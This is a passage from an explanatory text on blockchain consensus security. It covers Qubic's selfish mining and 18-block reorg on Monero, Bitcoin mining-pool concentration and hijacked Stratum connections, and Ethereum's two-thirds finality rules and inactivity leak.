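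After each week, Qubic also published its view keys, which let anyone identify the rewards paid to it. The keys confirmed the attributions but were less useful for the early weeks, from which many discarded blocks were missing. Combining the two lists gave 13,782 Qubic blocks out of 58,944, an average share of 23.38%.

Lee and Kim measured Qubic's hourly share and found that it approached or slightly exceeded 50% in several short intervals. Its daily and weekly shares never reached 51%. The hourly peaks are weak evidence of a majority because Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour. A pool with a constant 28% of the hashrate would find at least half of the blocks in about 1% of all hours, or about once every four days.

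Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which an unusual number of discarded blocks suggested that Qubic was withholding its own. Its share of the mining work averaged 28.33% in these periods. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that a selfish-mining pool with that share that loses nearly every tie will end up with 24.56% of the blocks in the final chain. Qubic got 25.75%, slightly more than predicted but about 9% less than it would have got by mining honestly. The discarded blocks later made mining easier, which recovered part of the loss, but Qubic's total reward was still 4.0% lower than with honest mining.

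Qubic changed its strategy over time. In some periods it released blocks roughly when the standard strategy would have, and in others it published earlier, while still two blocks ahead, to avoid a tie. Lee and Kim's formula for a cautious variant of this kind predicts a share of about 23.7% of the blocks, even less than for the standard strategy.

Lee and Kim found eleven cases in which Qubic mined two competing blocks on the same parent, nine of them between August 14 and 17. At most one of the two can stay in the chain, so the pool was wasting its own work, probably because it had failed to coordinate its miners.

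Block rewards may not have been the main purpose. Lee and Kim mention the idea of a *Goldfinger attack*, in which the attacker benefits from harming a currency rather than from mining it. The campaign also gave Qubic publicity. But there is no clear sign in market prices that Qubic benefited from either. Monero ended the period they examined down 1.0%, while QUBIC ended it down 43.2%. Many other things affect these prices, so the campaign's effect can't be isolated. The prices do show that a currency can go through weeks of disruption without the price collapse that is supposed to deter attackers.

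### The 18-block reorg

On September 14, 2025, Qubic published a branch it had kept secret, replacing 18 of Monero's blocks. FXStreet's *Monero suffers deepest-ever blockchain reorganization, invalidating 118 transactions* (2025) put the lost history at 36 minutes, the time 18 blocks take at Monero's normal rate, but the blocks' timestamps suggest it was closer to 70 minutes. A later count found 115 invalidated transactions rather than 118, and another 456 that moved to the new branch.

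These roughly 115 payments became invalid even though anyone involved may not have tried to spend the coins twice. To hide which coins a payment spends, Monero lists each one among 15 decoys and refers to all 16 by their positions in the ledger. When the 18 blocks disappeared, coins in that part of the ledger moved, so signatures that referred to the old positions no longer matched. Monero users must wait ten blocks before spending coins they receive, and decoys must be at least as old. This rule protects payments from reorgs of up to nine blocks, but this one was 18 blocks deep.

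The owners could sign their payments again with new decoys, but this would weaken their privacy, because anyone who compared the two versions could see which coin appeared in both and was therefore probably the real one. Nearly two weeks after the reorg, no merchant had publicly reported losing money.

According to Protos' *Qubic continues to wreak havoc on Monero with multiple reorgs*, Qubic claimed to be keeping its reorgs below the ten-block limit. Either it didn't keep to this or it had less control over its miners than it suggested.

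The reorg doesn't prove that Qubic had a majority that day. According to the timestamps, Qubic mined 20 blocks in 66 minutes. A pool with 40% of the hashrate would do that in about 5% of attempts, and one with 28% in about 0.2%. Qubic had been withholding blocks on and off for weeks, so it had many chances at such a run. A seller who trusted that Qubic lacked a majority would still have seen an 18-block-old payment disappear from the chain.

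### How the Monero community fought back

Qubic ran a public mining pool, so it had to send instructions to thousands of computers that it didn't control. Members of the Monero community connected to its network and recorded the instructions and the miners' solutions. They could sometimes use these to reconstruct a block that Qubic was keeping secret and publish it first, which destroyed Qubic's lead.

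Qubic began encrypting the solutions. Its first method was so simple that the community soon broke it, and Qubic then kept changing its methods and keys. Eventually it left some transactions out of the instructions and revealed them only when it published the block, so outsiders could no longer rebuild the block in time. Lee and Kim treat parts of this account as anecdotal because it comes from private messages and scattered discussions.

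The community also considered *detective mining*, in which other miners use information leaked from the pool to build on its secret branch. This would waste less work than extending a public branch that is about to lose. But the miners wouldn't know which transactions the secret blocks contain, so they couldn't safely add transactions to their own blocks. If the pool never revealed its blocks, the longest branch would stop processing payments. Some members also objected to helping the attacker's branch grow.

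### Checkpoints and limits on reorgs

An exchange can protect itself by waiting for more blocks before accepting a deposit. In the cost formula, doubling the wait doubles the price of an attack, which may be enough when the deposit is small. Waiting helps less when rented hashrate is cheap. Ethereum Classic's customers would have had to wait for thousands of blocks to be safe from the first attack of August 2020.

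Other defenses change which branch the software accepts. A *checkpoint* states that a certain block belongs to the true history. Software that uses it will not switch to any branch without that block, however much work the branch contains. Since 2014, Monero's developers have had an emergency system for distributing checkpoints through internet domain records. During Qubic's campaign, a post titled *Monero community input needed* asked whether to switch it on. Regular checkpoints could have prevented deep reorgs, but according to the post, they would have made the network less decentralized while they were in use. Whoever publishes the checkpoints decides which branch wins, so users would have to trust a few people again.

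A limit on reorg depth needs no publisher, because each participant's software refuses to replace more than, say, ten blocks. But participants don't all receive blocks at the same time. Suppose an attacker publishes a secret branch just as the public branch is growing from ten blocks past the fork to eleven. Participants who haven't yet received the eleventh block switch to the attacker's branch, and the rest refuse. Once both branches have grown further, neither group will accept the other's, and the network stays split until people intervene. Someone who was offline at the time can't tell which branch came first. The limit thus prevents deep reorgs but risks another kind of safety failure, in which two groups each regard a different history as settled.

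A softer rule penalizes a late branch instead of banning it. LexBlog's *Blockchain 51% Attacks* (2020) describes a proposal by the Horizen cryptocurrency project to delay the acceptance of a hidden branch, with a longer delay the more blocks it contains. The delay would give honest miners time to catch up. An attacker with a large enough majority can still win, but has to pay for more hashrate.

Monero's community also considered ChainLocks, which the currency Dash uses. A randomly chosen group of registered participants, called masternodes, confirms the first valid block it sees, and everyone then rejects branches without that block. A Dash representative quoted in Mugglehead's *Monero debates security overhaul after Qubic mining threat* argued that this prevents reorgs even by miners with a longer branch. The protection comes from a second vote, so users must now trust that enough masternodes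 are honest.

### Counterattacks

An exchange that loses a deposit can also rent hashrate and use it to extend the original branch, which still exists. If that branch again contains the most work, everyone's software switches back to it and the deposit returns. The attacker can respond in the same way, and so on.

Moroz and colleagues argue that the prospect of such a fight can prevent the first attack. They assume that each round costs more than the last, for instance because the currency keeps losing value, and that losing would also damage the exchange's reputation. Suppose the attacker moves first, $100,000 is at stake, the exchange's reputation is worth another $50,000, and the rounds cost $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and so on.

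The attacker would never pay $140,000 for the seventh round to win $100,000. The exchange, with $150,000 at stake, would therefore pay $120,000 for the sixth and win. Knowing this, the attacker has no reason to pay for the fifth round, so the exchange can win with the fourth. The attacker therefore won't pay for the third, and the exchange can win with the second. An attacker who thinks this through won't spend $20,000 on the first round.

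The conclusion depends heavily on costs rising from round to round. If every round cost $20,000, there would be no last round to reason backward from. In 2019, Vorick analyzed a similar contest without assuming that attacks become less profitable, and concluded that counterattacks would not deter anyone. The argument also requires the attacker to believe that the exchange is able and willing to fight. Bonneau had objected in 2016 that recipients would have to watch the chain constantly and be ready to mine. Moroz and his co-authors agree that this is difficult at present and that it changes what users of proof of work have to do.

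*ADESS* (2023), which proposes a proof-of-work protocol that discourages double spends, argues that blockchains may be less vulnerable than Budish's analysis implies because victims might retaliate. That seems right for a large exchange with staff on call, but retaliation is of little use to a shop or a private seller, who would have to find a majority of the hashrate within hours. Even a successful counterattack causes another deep reorg for everyone else, and the side prepared to spend more wins.

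Moroz and his co-authors found preliminary signs that victims retaliated on Bitcoin Gold in early 2020. Lovejoy concluded from the attacks his system detected that fighting back may be a workable defense against an attacker who wants to make money.

Lovejoy once noticed an attack on Vertcoin while it was in progress and intervened, as he recounts in Castle Island's *James Lovejoy on detecting and mitigating double-spends*. Outsiders cannot see an attacker's secret branch, but they may be able to see the preparations. According to The Block's *How MIT’s 'Pool Detective' could help prevent attacks on blockchains* (2020), researchers at the Digital Currency Initiative were building tools to watch mining pools and rental markets, so that an exchange could stop crediting deposits when someone suddenly rents a large amount of hashrate. Such a warning helps only if the attacker gets the machines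 from a market that outsiders can observe.

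## Mining pools and who controls the votes

In 2014, one operator gained control of more than half of Bitcoin's hashrate without anyone having to rent a machine. Miners had directed their hashrate there themselves, because most of them prefer a regular income to a rare windfall.

### How a pool works

In 2026, a miner with a handful of modern machines has about one millionth of Bitcoin's hashrate. The network produces about 52,560 blocks a year, so this miner finds one every 19 years on average and has a 59% chance of finding none in ten years. The miner still has to pay for electricity every month. Dashjr (2023), in *Message from OCEAN founder Luke Dashjr*, recalls starting a pool in 2011 because miners had to work together to have "any regularity in payouts".

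A pool with 30% of the hashrate finds about 43 blocks a day. If the miner joins it and gets 1/300,000 of each reward, the miner earns the same average income as before, minus the operator's fee, but receives it daily.

1. The operator keeps a full copy of the ledger, picks transactions from the queue and assembles a *block template*, a candidate block that lacks only the solution to the puzzle. The first transaction in it, the *coinbase transaction*, pays out the block reward, usually to the operator.
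2. The operator's server turns the template into jobs and sends them to the miners, usually through a protocol called Stratum.
3. The miners' machines search for a solution. They also report hashes that miss the network's target but meet an easier one set by the pool. These partial solutions can't extend the chain, but their number shows how much work each miner has done.
4. When a hash meets the network's target, the operator publishes the block. The miner who found it can't redirect the reward, because changing the coinbase transaction would change the hash.
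5. The operator pays the miners according to their partial solutions.

Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* lists three of the five largest pools (Foundry, AntPool and SpiderPool) as paying a fixed price per partial solution. Their miners earn the same even on days when the pool finds few blocks, and the operator covers the shortfall.

Each job the pool operator sends out specifies the block to build on. Miners vote for a branch by extending it, so the operator chooses which branch the owners' machines vote for. An owner can join another pool or switch the machines off, but can't make a job extend a different block.

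Operators use this power when two blocks compete. *Mining Pool Behavior during Forks* (2024), by the pseudonymous developer b10c, records the jobs that pools sent to their miners during several forks. In one fork, every pool, including Foundry, first built on a block from AntPool. About 30 seconds later, Foundry moved its miners to a competing block of its own. They found the next block on top of it, so Foundry earned the rewards for both blocks and AntPool lost its reward.

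Foundry had a good reason to depart from the first-seen rule and favor its own block. A pool is equally likely to find the next block on either branch, but if it finds one on its own branch, it earns two rewards instead of one. In three other forks, AntPool did the opposite and moved its miners from its own block to a rival's. b10c guessed that the cause might be a limitation of AntPool's software.

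### GHash.io

In June 2014, GHash.io, a pool owned by the cryptocurrency exchange CEX.io, briefly had more than half of Bitcoin's hashrate. The news reportedly pushed the price of a bitcoin from $633 to $600, and Peter Todd, a prominent Bitcoin developer, sold half of his holdings.

The following month, GHash.io promised to stay below 40% and asked other pools to do the same. It also proposed a committee of pools, Bitcoin businesses and specialists to watch for similar cases. Nothing in Bitcoin's software enforced the promise, and a pool just under 40% would still have about a 50% chance of outpacing everyone else over six blocks. GHash.io had stopped mining by the end of 2015, after the price of bitcoin fell.

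A promise to stay below 40% is useful only if outsiders can tell which operator is behind each block. That has since become harder.

### Counting the operators

Most pools identify their blocks by putting a short text tag, such as "/F2Pool/", into the coinbase transaction, and many also reuse the same payout addresses. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, b10c (2025) used a public list of these tags and addresses to assign blocks to pools, and averaged each pool's share over 31 days. The averaging smooths out noisy daily counts. A pool with 30% of the hashrate finds 43 blocks on an average day, but 37 or 49 would not be unusual.

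In April 2025, Foundry had 30% by this count, AntPool 19%, ViaBTC 14.5%, F2Pool 10% and MARA Pool 5%. b10c tracked concentration over time by adding up the shares of the largest pools. The top two together had less than 30% in May 2017, when mining was least concentrated, and more than 55% by December 2023.

The tag on a block names a pool, but that pool may not have built the template. Observers noticed that AntPool and several smaller pools were sending nearly identical templates. Independent operators would rarely do this, because each receives new transactions at slightly different times and makes its own choices about them. The smaller pools are probably proxies that pass on AntPool's jobs after replacing the tag and payout address with their own.

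A small pool may have a good reason to pass its work to a larger one. With 1.5% of the hashrate, a pool finds about 65 blocks a month, and the number typically varies by about 12%. A pool with 30% finds about 1,300, with a typical variation of 3%. A small operator who promises fixed payments could go broke in an unlucky month, and passing the work on would remove that risk. This is only a plausible motive, since the pools haven't explained their arrangements.

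b10c listed ten presumed proxies, including Binance Pool, Luxor and Braiins. The evidence for eight of them includes similar templates. For some, it also includes invalid jobs, which are telling because separate operators are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. If the whole group counts as one pool, it had about 40% of the hashrate in 2023 and the first half of 2024. Together with Foundry, it had 60% to 70% over the two years before the study, and six pools mined 96% to 99% of all blocks.

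The group's membership is inferred, and nobody outside it knows when each pool joined. b10c treated all of them as members from the start of 2023, which probably makes the figures for that year slightly too high. The group also may not act as one voter. During a fork in August 2026, its pools did not all mine on the same block, according to the discussion thread *spiderpool mines two blocks at same height 963853* (2026). Poolin, one of the presumed proxies, may have been getting its templates from a different computer than AntPool was.

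D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* gives shares for the month to mid-June 2026, again by block tag. Foundry had 27% and AntPool 19%, and a majority required three pools. If the proxies on the 2025 list still belonged to AntPool's group, that group had 30.5% and needed only Foundry to form a majority. The table compares the two ways of counting.

| Period | AntPool's presumed proxies | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
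|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Counted separately | Under 30% | Under 65% |
| 2019 to 2022 | Counted separately | About 35% | About 75% |
| December 2023 | Counted separately | Over 55% | 90% |
| Two years to April 2025 | Counted with AntPool | 60% to 70% | 96% to 99% |
| Mid-May to mid-June 2026 | Counted separately | 46% | 82% |
| Mid-May to mid-June 2026 | Counted with AntPool | 58% | 94% |

D-Central also measures market concentration by the standard method of summing the squared percentage shares. The total is 1,491 when blocks are grouped by tag, just below 1,500, where the page's scale changes from "unconcentrated" to moderately concentrated. It rises to about 2,030 when the proxies are merged. The result also depends on whether SpiderPool, which had 10% of the blocks in June 2026, is a proxy. In 2025, there was too little evidence to count it as one, but if it were, AntPool's group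 would have had 41% of the blocks.

The number of pools may have fallen since then. *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (Brooks, 2026) reported that Binance would close its pool on November 10, after the pool had lost 68% of its hashrate since December. The article was machine-generated, and no editor reviewed it. If Binance Pool was already passing on AntPool's jobs, its closure reduces the number of pools but not the number of independent sources of templates.

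### Foundry's seven blocks in a row

On March 23, 2026, Foundry mined seven Bitcoin blocks in a row, and two blocks by other pools dropped out of the chain. b10c (2026), in *Two block reorg at height 941880*, and others who monitor the network reconstructed what had happened.

AntPool published a block at 15:49:53 UTC, and Foundry's miners found a competing block at almost the same time. About two minutes later, ViaBTC extended AntPool's block, and Foundry's miners again found a competing block almost at once. At 15:55, Foundry extended its own branch to three blocks. The rest of the network switched to that longer branch, so AntPool and ViaBTC each lost a block.

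A participant called Zawy12 suspected selfish mining. Announcements of Foundry's first two blocks reached most of the network only after a long delay, as if Foundry had kept the blocks secret. Matthias Grundmann, who also monitors the network, received announcements of AntPool's block from 9,914 computers but of Foundry's first block from only 36.

The way the standard Bitcoin software announces blocks could also explain this without any wrongdoing by Foundry. A computer that already has one block at a given height doesn't announce a second one that only ties with it, so even if Foundry published its blocks immediately, they would have stopped spreading after a step or two. b10c set up a small test network with the standard software, repeated the sequence of events and got the same result.

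Selfish mining would also have earned less than honest mining. By Eyal and Sirer's formula, a pool with 30% of the hashrate that loses its ties gets about 27% of the rewards. An accident is therefore the better explanation, although the monitoring data can't rule out that Foundry delayed a block on purpose.

The streak isn't evidence of a majority either, because a pool with 30% of the hashrate should have about eight runs of seven or more blocks a year. Two-block reorgs are much rarer. Anthony Towns, another participant in the discussion, estimated from past cases that one occurs about every three years.

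The best evidence of who was in control is a log of jobs that one of Foundry's miners received and shared. The miner's machines worked on AntPool's block for about one second after it arrived, and later on ViaBTC's block for 1.3 seconds, before Foundry moved them back to its own branch each time. Every other pool whose jobs observers could see was extending the AntPool and ViaBTC branch. Foundry's operator thus committed its miners' hashrate to the branch that won, although hardly anyone else was mining on it.

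### Hijacked connections

Someone other than the pool operator can also take over miners' hashrate. In early November 2026, miners in Brazil noticed their machines were running at full speed while their pool reported no work from them. Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT* explains that an attacker had diverted the connection between the miners and the pool.

Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. An attacker who forges an announcement can draw in traffic meant for somebody else. The miners' machines lost their connection, reconnected to the same address and reached an impostor server, which sent them its own jobs. Stratum V1, the version of the mining protocol most miners use, sends everything unencrypted and gives a machine no way to check which server it has reached.

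Braiins counted 19 episodes in Latin America between November 7 and 12, each affecting 120 to 400 mining sites. Four larger episodes followed on November 20, mostly in Europe. They affected 1,050 to 1,600 sites each, lasted 6 to 49 minutes, and diverted up to 1.9 exahashes (1.9 billion billion attempts) per second.

The attacker seems to have wanted money rather than votes. Whale Alert's *Forged internet routes hijacked Bitcoin mining traffic* (2026) reports that the work went to the attacker's account at another pool. If so, that pool's operator probably built the block templates, perhaps without knowing that the hashrate was stolen. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) reports that the diverted rewards were worth less than $17,000.

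These attacks were far too small to threaten Bitcoin. Judging by figures from Hashrate Index, Bitcoin's total hash rate was about 1,000 exahashes per second in the spring of 2026, so the largest attack, at 1.9 exahashes per second, diverted about 0.2% of it. An attacker would need more than 250 times as much to control half. But the same machines could mine a smaller currency that uses the same puzzle, where that much might be a large share of the total.

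The method could work on a larger scale. Braiins reports that the vast majority of hashrate uses unencrypted connections and that forged announcements have targeted the addresses of most large pools. It recommends encrypted connections and has released free software that adds them for older machines. Braiins has an interest in raising the alarm, because its own pool supports encrypted connections and could attract worried miners. But the weakness is well established. Researchers at Dell SecureWorks documented the same method in 2014. Virus Bulletin's *$83k in bitcoins 'stolen' through BGP hijack* (2014) reports that it had brought the attackers about $83,000. The researchers' account, now on Sophos's website, describes miners who kept receiving work but no longer received rewards.

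A pool can also misdirect its members' hashrate by mistake. In August 2026, supporters of BIP-110, a disputed change to Bitcoin's rules, started a breakaway chain. For about 18 hours, the pool OCEAN sent some of its miners templates for this chain, according to The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits*. *BIP-110 Fork Stalls as OCEAN Fallout Deepens* (Le, 2026) adds that these miners had selected a different option and that OCEAN admitted the error. OCEAN promised to refund them about 0.3 bitcoin in total.

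### Would a large pool attack?

Defenders of the present arrangement point out that a pool's members supply its hashrate and can leave within minutes by entering another pool's address. This is a good safeguard against slow misbehavior, such as refusing certain people's payments for months. It is weaker against a double spend, which can be over within hours, possibly before the members notice it and leave.

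A pool that mines a secret branch is detectable in principle, because it has to send out jobs that name an unpublished block. Monero's community used such jobs to track Qubic. Observers routinely record the jobs of many large Bitcoin pools, but in March 2026 neither b10c nor the operator of a website that collects mining jobs could get any from Foundry, the largest pool. Outsiders had to wait for a Foundry miner to share a log.

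Miners may not notice a problem from their income either, because a fixed price per partial solution pays them the same whatever happens to the pool's blocks. Foundry lost about half of the blocks it found over some 20 hours in September 2025, probably through a technical fault, according to a reconstruction from traces on two smaller blockchains. The lost rewards came to about 47 bitcoin. Network monitors recorded none of the lost blocks at the time, and the losses became known only in 2026.

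Miners who leave a pool can't be sure that their new one has a different operator. A miner who moved from AntPool to one of its presumed proxies would still be working on AntPool's block templates.

Another defense is that an attack would ruin the pool's own business. Suppose a pool with 30% of the hashrate keeps 2% of the block rewards as its fee. At 3.125 bitcoin per block and $80,000 per bitcoin, the fee brings in about $216,000 a day, or $79 million a year. If an attack drove all the members away, the operator's lost fees would exceed the gain from a $20 million theft after about three months, but would take nearly 13 years to match a $1 billion theft.

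A pool's operator has less to lose from an attack than the members whose machines it directs. Much of the loss in the machines' value, which Budish counted as a deterrent, would fall on those members. AntPool is a partial exception because its owner, Bitmain, makes mining machines and would lose its market as well.

Past behavior is the best argument for the pools. No large Bitcoin pool is known to have used a majority to double-spend, although GHash.io had the opportunity in 2014, and Foundry and AntPool's presumed group could have done it together for years. This is good evidence that the companies running these pools don't want to attack Bitcoin, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone else gained control of their servers. An intruder doesn't care about the pool's future fees, and the thefts from custody committees show that attackers do break into companies with strong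 reasons to keep them out. If AntPool supplies its presumed proxies, two break-ins could give an intruder control of more than half of Bitcoin's hashrate, at least until the operators or miners reacted.

### Letting miners build their own templates

Stratum V2 encrypts the connection between miners and the pool. This protects miners from impostors, but the pool still controls the vote. An optional part of Stratum V2, *job declaration*, lets miners build their own templates. OCEAN offers a similar system, DATUM.

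In both systems, the miner runs the Bitcoin software and keeps a full copy of the ledger. The miner chooses the transactions and the block to build on, while the pool specifies how the coinbase transaction must pay out the reward. The miner reports partial solutions as before, and the pool checks them and divides the income.

Letting pool members build their own templates can spread out the votes even if the income remains concentrated. Suppose a pool has 40% of the hashrate and all its members build their own templates. The operator can't move them to a secret branch by changing a job, because each member's computer follows the branch with the most work among those it knows of. The operator could still refuse to pay for templates it dislikes, but the members would see the refusal and could leave. A pool that builds the templates itself can redirect its members' work without asking them.

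In the Foundry race, for example, none of OCEAN's DATUM miners built on Foundry's first two blocks, according to OCEAN's Jason Hughes. Those miners ran around a thousand computers in different parts of the world, and each computer had to choose between the branches. Foundry had about ten times as much hashrate, and its operator chose the branch for all of its miners.

Block tags can't measure this change, because a count by tag treats OCEAN as a single pool no matter how many of its miners build their own templates. Such a count overstates how concentrated mining is when miners choose their own blocks, and understates it when pools act as proxies.

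So far, few miners build their own templates. OCEAN had less than 1% of the hashrate in April 2025 and 2.9% in June 2026, and the BIP-110 mistake shows that some of its members were still using the pool's templates. Building templates requires maintaining another computer. According to Hashrate Index, OCEAN pays members from the blocks it finds, so their income varies with the pool's luck.

b10c suggests that some big American mining companies could leave the Foundry pool and mine alone. A company with 2% of the hashrate would find about 86 blocks a month, so it needs a pool much less than someone who would otherwise wait 19 years for a block.

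## Two-thirds thresholds in proof of stake

A validator in proof of stake can back two competing branches without spending more, by signing two messages, whereas a miner has to split its machines between them. To guard against this, Ethereum, which switched from proof of work to proof of stake in 2022, makes a block final only after validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Validators who sign contradictory votes lose some or all of their deposits.

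### Staking and voting

To become a validator on Ethereum, someone deposits at least 32 ether and runs software that votes on blocks and occasionally proposes one. Votes count in proportion to deposits. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an *epoch* of 6.4 minutes. In each slot, one validator is chosen at random to propose a block, and a committee of validators votes. Every validator votes once per epoch.

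A vote names the block that the validator considers the newest in the chain. If branches compete, the software follows the one with the most votes, so the chain keeps growing even when many validators are offline. The vote also names two *checkpoints*, blocks at the boundaries between epochs. The checkpoint votes decide which blocks are final, meaning nobody can reverse them unless a large share of the validators breaks the rules. A block currently takes about 15 minutes to become final, according to *SoK* (Saraswat and Nag, 2025), a survey of research on faster methods.

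### Why two thirds

Suppose there are 100 validators with equal deposits, and a block needs 67 votes to become final. Two conflicting blocks would need 134 votes between them. Since there are only 100 validators, at least 34 must have voted for both. Honest validators never vote for both, so 33 corrupt ones can't finalize two conflicting blocks.

The number of votes required again trades safety against liveness.

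| Votes required, out of 100 | Double voters needed for a contradiction | Absences that stop finality |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | 50 |
| 67 | 34 | 34 |
| 80 | 60 | 21 |
| 90 | 80 | 11 |

With 100 validators and a threshold of 67 votes, the system tolerates 33 corrupt validators, whether they vote twice or not at all. In general, tolerating f corrupt validators requires at least 3f + 1 validators.

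This bound dates back to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). In a later note on the paper, Lamport wrote that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one fault. The paper proved that it takes four. It also relied on counting overlaps. If at most m of n processors are faulty, any two groups that each contain more than (n + m)/2 processors share more than m members. At least one shared member works correctly, so the two groups can't have settled on different values.

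Pease and colleagues also found that the bound disappears if processors sign their messages and the messages arrive on time. A faulty processor can then lie about its own value but can't misreport what another processor said. Ethereum's validators sign their votes, but this result doesn't remove their need for a two-thirds rule unless the votes also arrive on time.

Proof-of-stake protocols need a two-thirds threshold because messages on the internet can be late. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) proved that the one-third bound on corrupt participants returns, even with signatures, if nobody knows in advance how long messages may take. The proof divides the participants into three groups, say of 33 validators each, in a protocol meant to tolerate 33 corrupt ones. The first group initially favors block A and the third favors block B. The second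 group is corrupt, and messages between the first and third groups are badly delayed.

The middle group votes for A when it talks to the first group and for B when it talks to the third. The first group sees 66 validators supporting A and hears nothing from the other 33. It can't wait for them indefinitely, because they might be corrupt and never answer, so it settles on A. The third group settles on B for the same reason. Signatures don't prevent this, since nobody forges anything. They prove the middle group's guilt once the two honest groups compare messages, but by then both have decided.

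### Ethereum's finality rule

Ethereum's rule for finalizing blocks comes from *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017), which proposed it as an addition to a proof-of-work chain. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) combined it with the rule for choosing between branches by counting votes.

A checkpoint vote names two checkpoints on the same branch, a source and a later target. If validators with at least two thirds of the deposits cast the same vote, they create a *supermajority link* from the source to the target. A checkpoint is *justified* if such a link leads to it from another justified checkpoint, and the first block of the chain counts as justified. A justified checkpoint becomes *finalized* when a supermajority link leads from it to the next checkpoint.

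For example, suppose checkpoint 10 is justified. If validators with two thirds of the stake then vote for the link from 10 to 11, their votes justify checkpoint 11 and finalize checkpoint 10. In the next epoch, a two-thirds vote for the link from 11 to 12 finalizes checkpoint 11. Justification shows that validators with two thirds of the stake supported a checkpoint, and finalization shows that two thirds also knew it had this support.

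Validators must obey two rules. They may not cast two different votes with targets at the same height, such as votes for two rival checkpoints at height 11. They also may not cast a vote that surrounds another of their votes, as a vote from height 9 to 12 surrounds one from 10 to 11. Anyone who finds two signed votes from one validator that break either rule can submit them to the chain as evidence. The validator then loses some or all of its deposit, a penalty called *slashing*.

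These rules are enough to identify validators responsible for any two conflicting final checkpoints, as long as everyone counts the same deposits. Suppose checkpoint 10 became final through the link from 10 to 11, and a conflicting checkpoint 20 became final on a rival branch. The rival branch needs its own series of supermajority links leading up to 20. If one of those links ends at height 10 or 11, validators holding two thirds of the deposits voted for it, and validators holding two thirds voted for a different target at the same height. Validators holding at least one third of the deposits must have voted for both.

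If none of the links ends at 10 or 11, one of them must skip both heights, for instance by going from 9 to 12. That link surrounds the link from 10 to 11, and again at least a third of the stake voted for both links. Either way, the signatures prove that validators with at least a third of the deposits broke a rule.

This property is called *accountable safety*. The definition in *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) also requires that the evidence not incriminate honest validators, except with negligible probability. Buterin and Griffith also proved that if validators with two thirds of the stake follow the protocol, they can always finalize a new checkpoint without anyone committing an offense, whatever happened before.

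Under the rules in their paper, a validator lost its whole deposit for any offense. Ethereum now punishes isolated offenses lightly, according to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* on its website. A slashed validator with 32 ether immediately loses about 0.008 ether, and its removal from the network takes 36 days. On day 18 it pays a further penalty, which grows with the amount of stake slashed around the same time. An operator who accidentally runs one validator on two machines therefore loses little, but participants in a large coordinated attack can lose their full deposits.

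### What each share of the stake can do

*Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the same website, describes the new powers an attacker gains at one third, one half and two thirds of the stake.

| Attacker's share | Powers |
|---|---|
| More than one third | Block finality by not voting. With enough control over message timing, finalize two conflicting blocks, at the cost of its deposits |
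| More than one half | Also decide which branch grows, leave out other people's transactions and reverse recent blocks |
| More than two thirds | Also finalize its chosen branch without any honest votes |

To finalize two conflicting blocks with 34% of the stake, the attacker has to show one block first to half of the honest validators and the other block first to the rest. Each block then gets 33% from honest validators and 34% from the attacker, or 67% in total. The attacker's votes are slashable, and this much control over message timing is hard to achieve on a real network.

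As in proof of work, even an attacker with all of the votes can't spend other people's coins or create coins against the rules.

Attackers with less than a third of the stake can sometimes displace single blocks. Suppose an attacker has 30 of the 100 votes in every slot and gets to propose a block, B. It keeps B and its 30 votes secret until an honest validator publishes a block, C, in the next slot, and then releases them. B leads by 30 votes to none, so honest validators vote for B, and C is left out of the chain.

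To prevent this, Ethereum's software temporarily adds 40 votes to a block that arrives on time. Honest validators therefore vote for C, which gets 70 votes against the attacker's 60 from the two slots. An attacker with 34 votes per slot would still win, 68 to 66.

Buying these shares would be very expensive. Validators had 43.8 million ether at stake at the end of September 2026, or 35.9% of the supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). A newcomer's deposit increases the total, so reaching one third would take another 21.9 million ether, worth about $45 billion at the November 10 price of roughly $2,070. Reaching one half would take 43.8 million, or about $91 billion. Two thirds would take 87.6 million, more than the roughly 78 million that were unstaked. An attacker who takes over existing validators would not have to buy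 this ether.

### Restoring finality after validators disappear

If more than a third of the stake went offline permanently, no checkpoint could get two thirds of the votes. Buterin and Griffith therefore proposed an *inactivity leak*, which drains the deposits of absent validators until those still voting hold two thirds of the remaining deposits.

On Ethereum, the leak starts after more than four epochs without finality, or about 26 minutes. As eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, explains, a validator that stays offline loses a fraction t/2²⁴ of its balance in the t-th epoch. This is tiny at first, but it adds up roughly with the square of the time. After t epochs, the share of the balance that remains is approximately

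e^(−t²/2²⁵).

An absent validator still has about 61% of its balance after 18 days. If 40% of the stake goes offline, the other 60% will make up two thirds of the remaining stake once the offline share has shrunk to 30% of the original total. According to the formula, this takes about 3,100 epochs.

| Stake offline | Loss to absent validators before finality returns | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7% | 7 days |
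| 40% | 25% | 14 days |
| 50% | 50% | About 3 weeks |

The software also removes validators once their balance has fallen by about half, which takes almost three weeks. Finality should therefore return after roughly that time even if most of the stake is offline, although a queue for removals could delay it further. Ethereum's main network first entered a leak on May 12, 2023, when finality was delayed for nine epochs, or about an hour.

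The leak creates an exception to accountable safety, as Buterin and Griffith acknowledge. Suppose a network failure separates the validators into two halves for a month. Each half appears absent to the other, so its deposits shrink in the other's records. After about three weeks, each half has two thirds of the deposits in its own records, and the two halves finalize different histories. Nobody has voted twice, so nobody can be slashed. The proof no longer applies because the two sides disagree about how much stake each validator has.

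eth2book describes such a permanent split as an assumed reasonable outcome when people can't fix a problem within a few weeks. The alternative would be to let the chain go without finality until they did.

### Can penalties replace trust?

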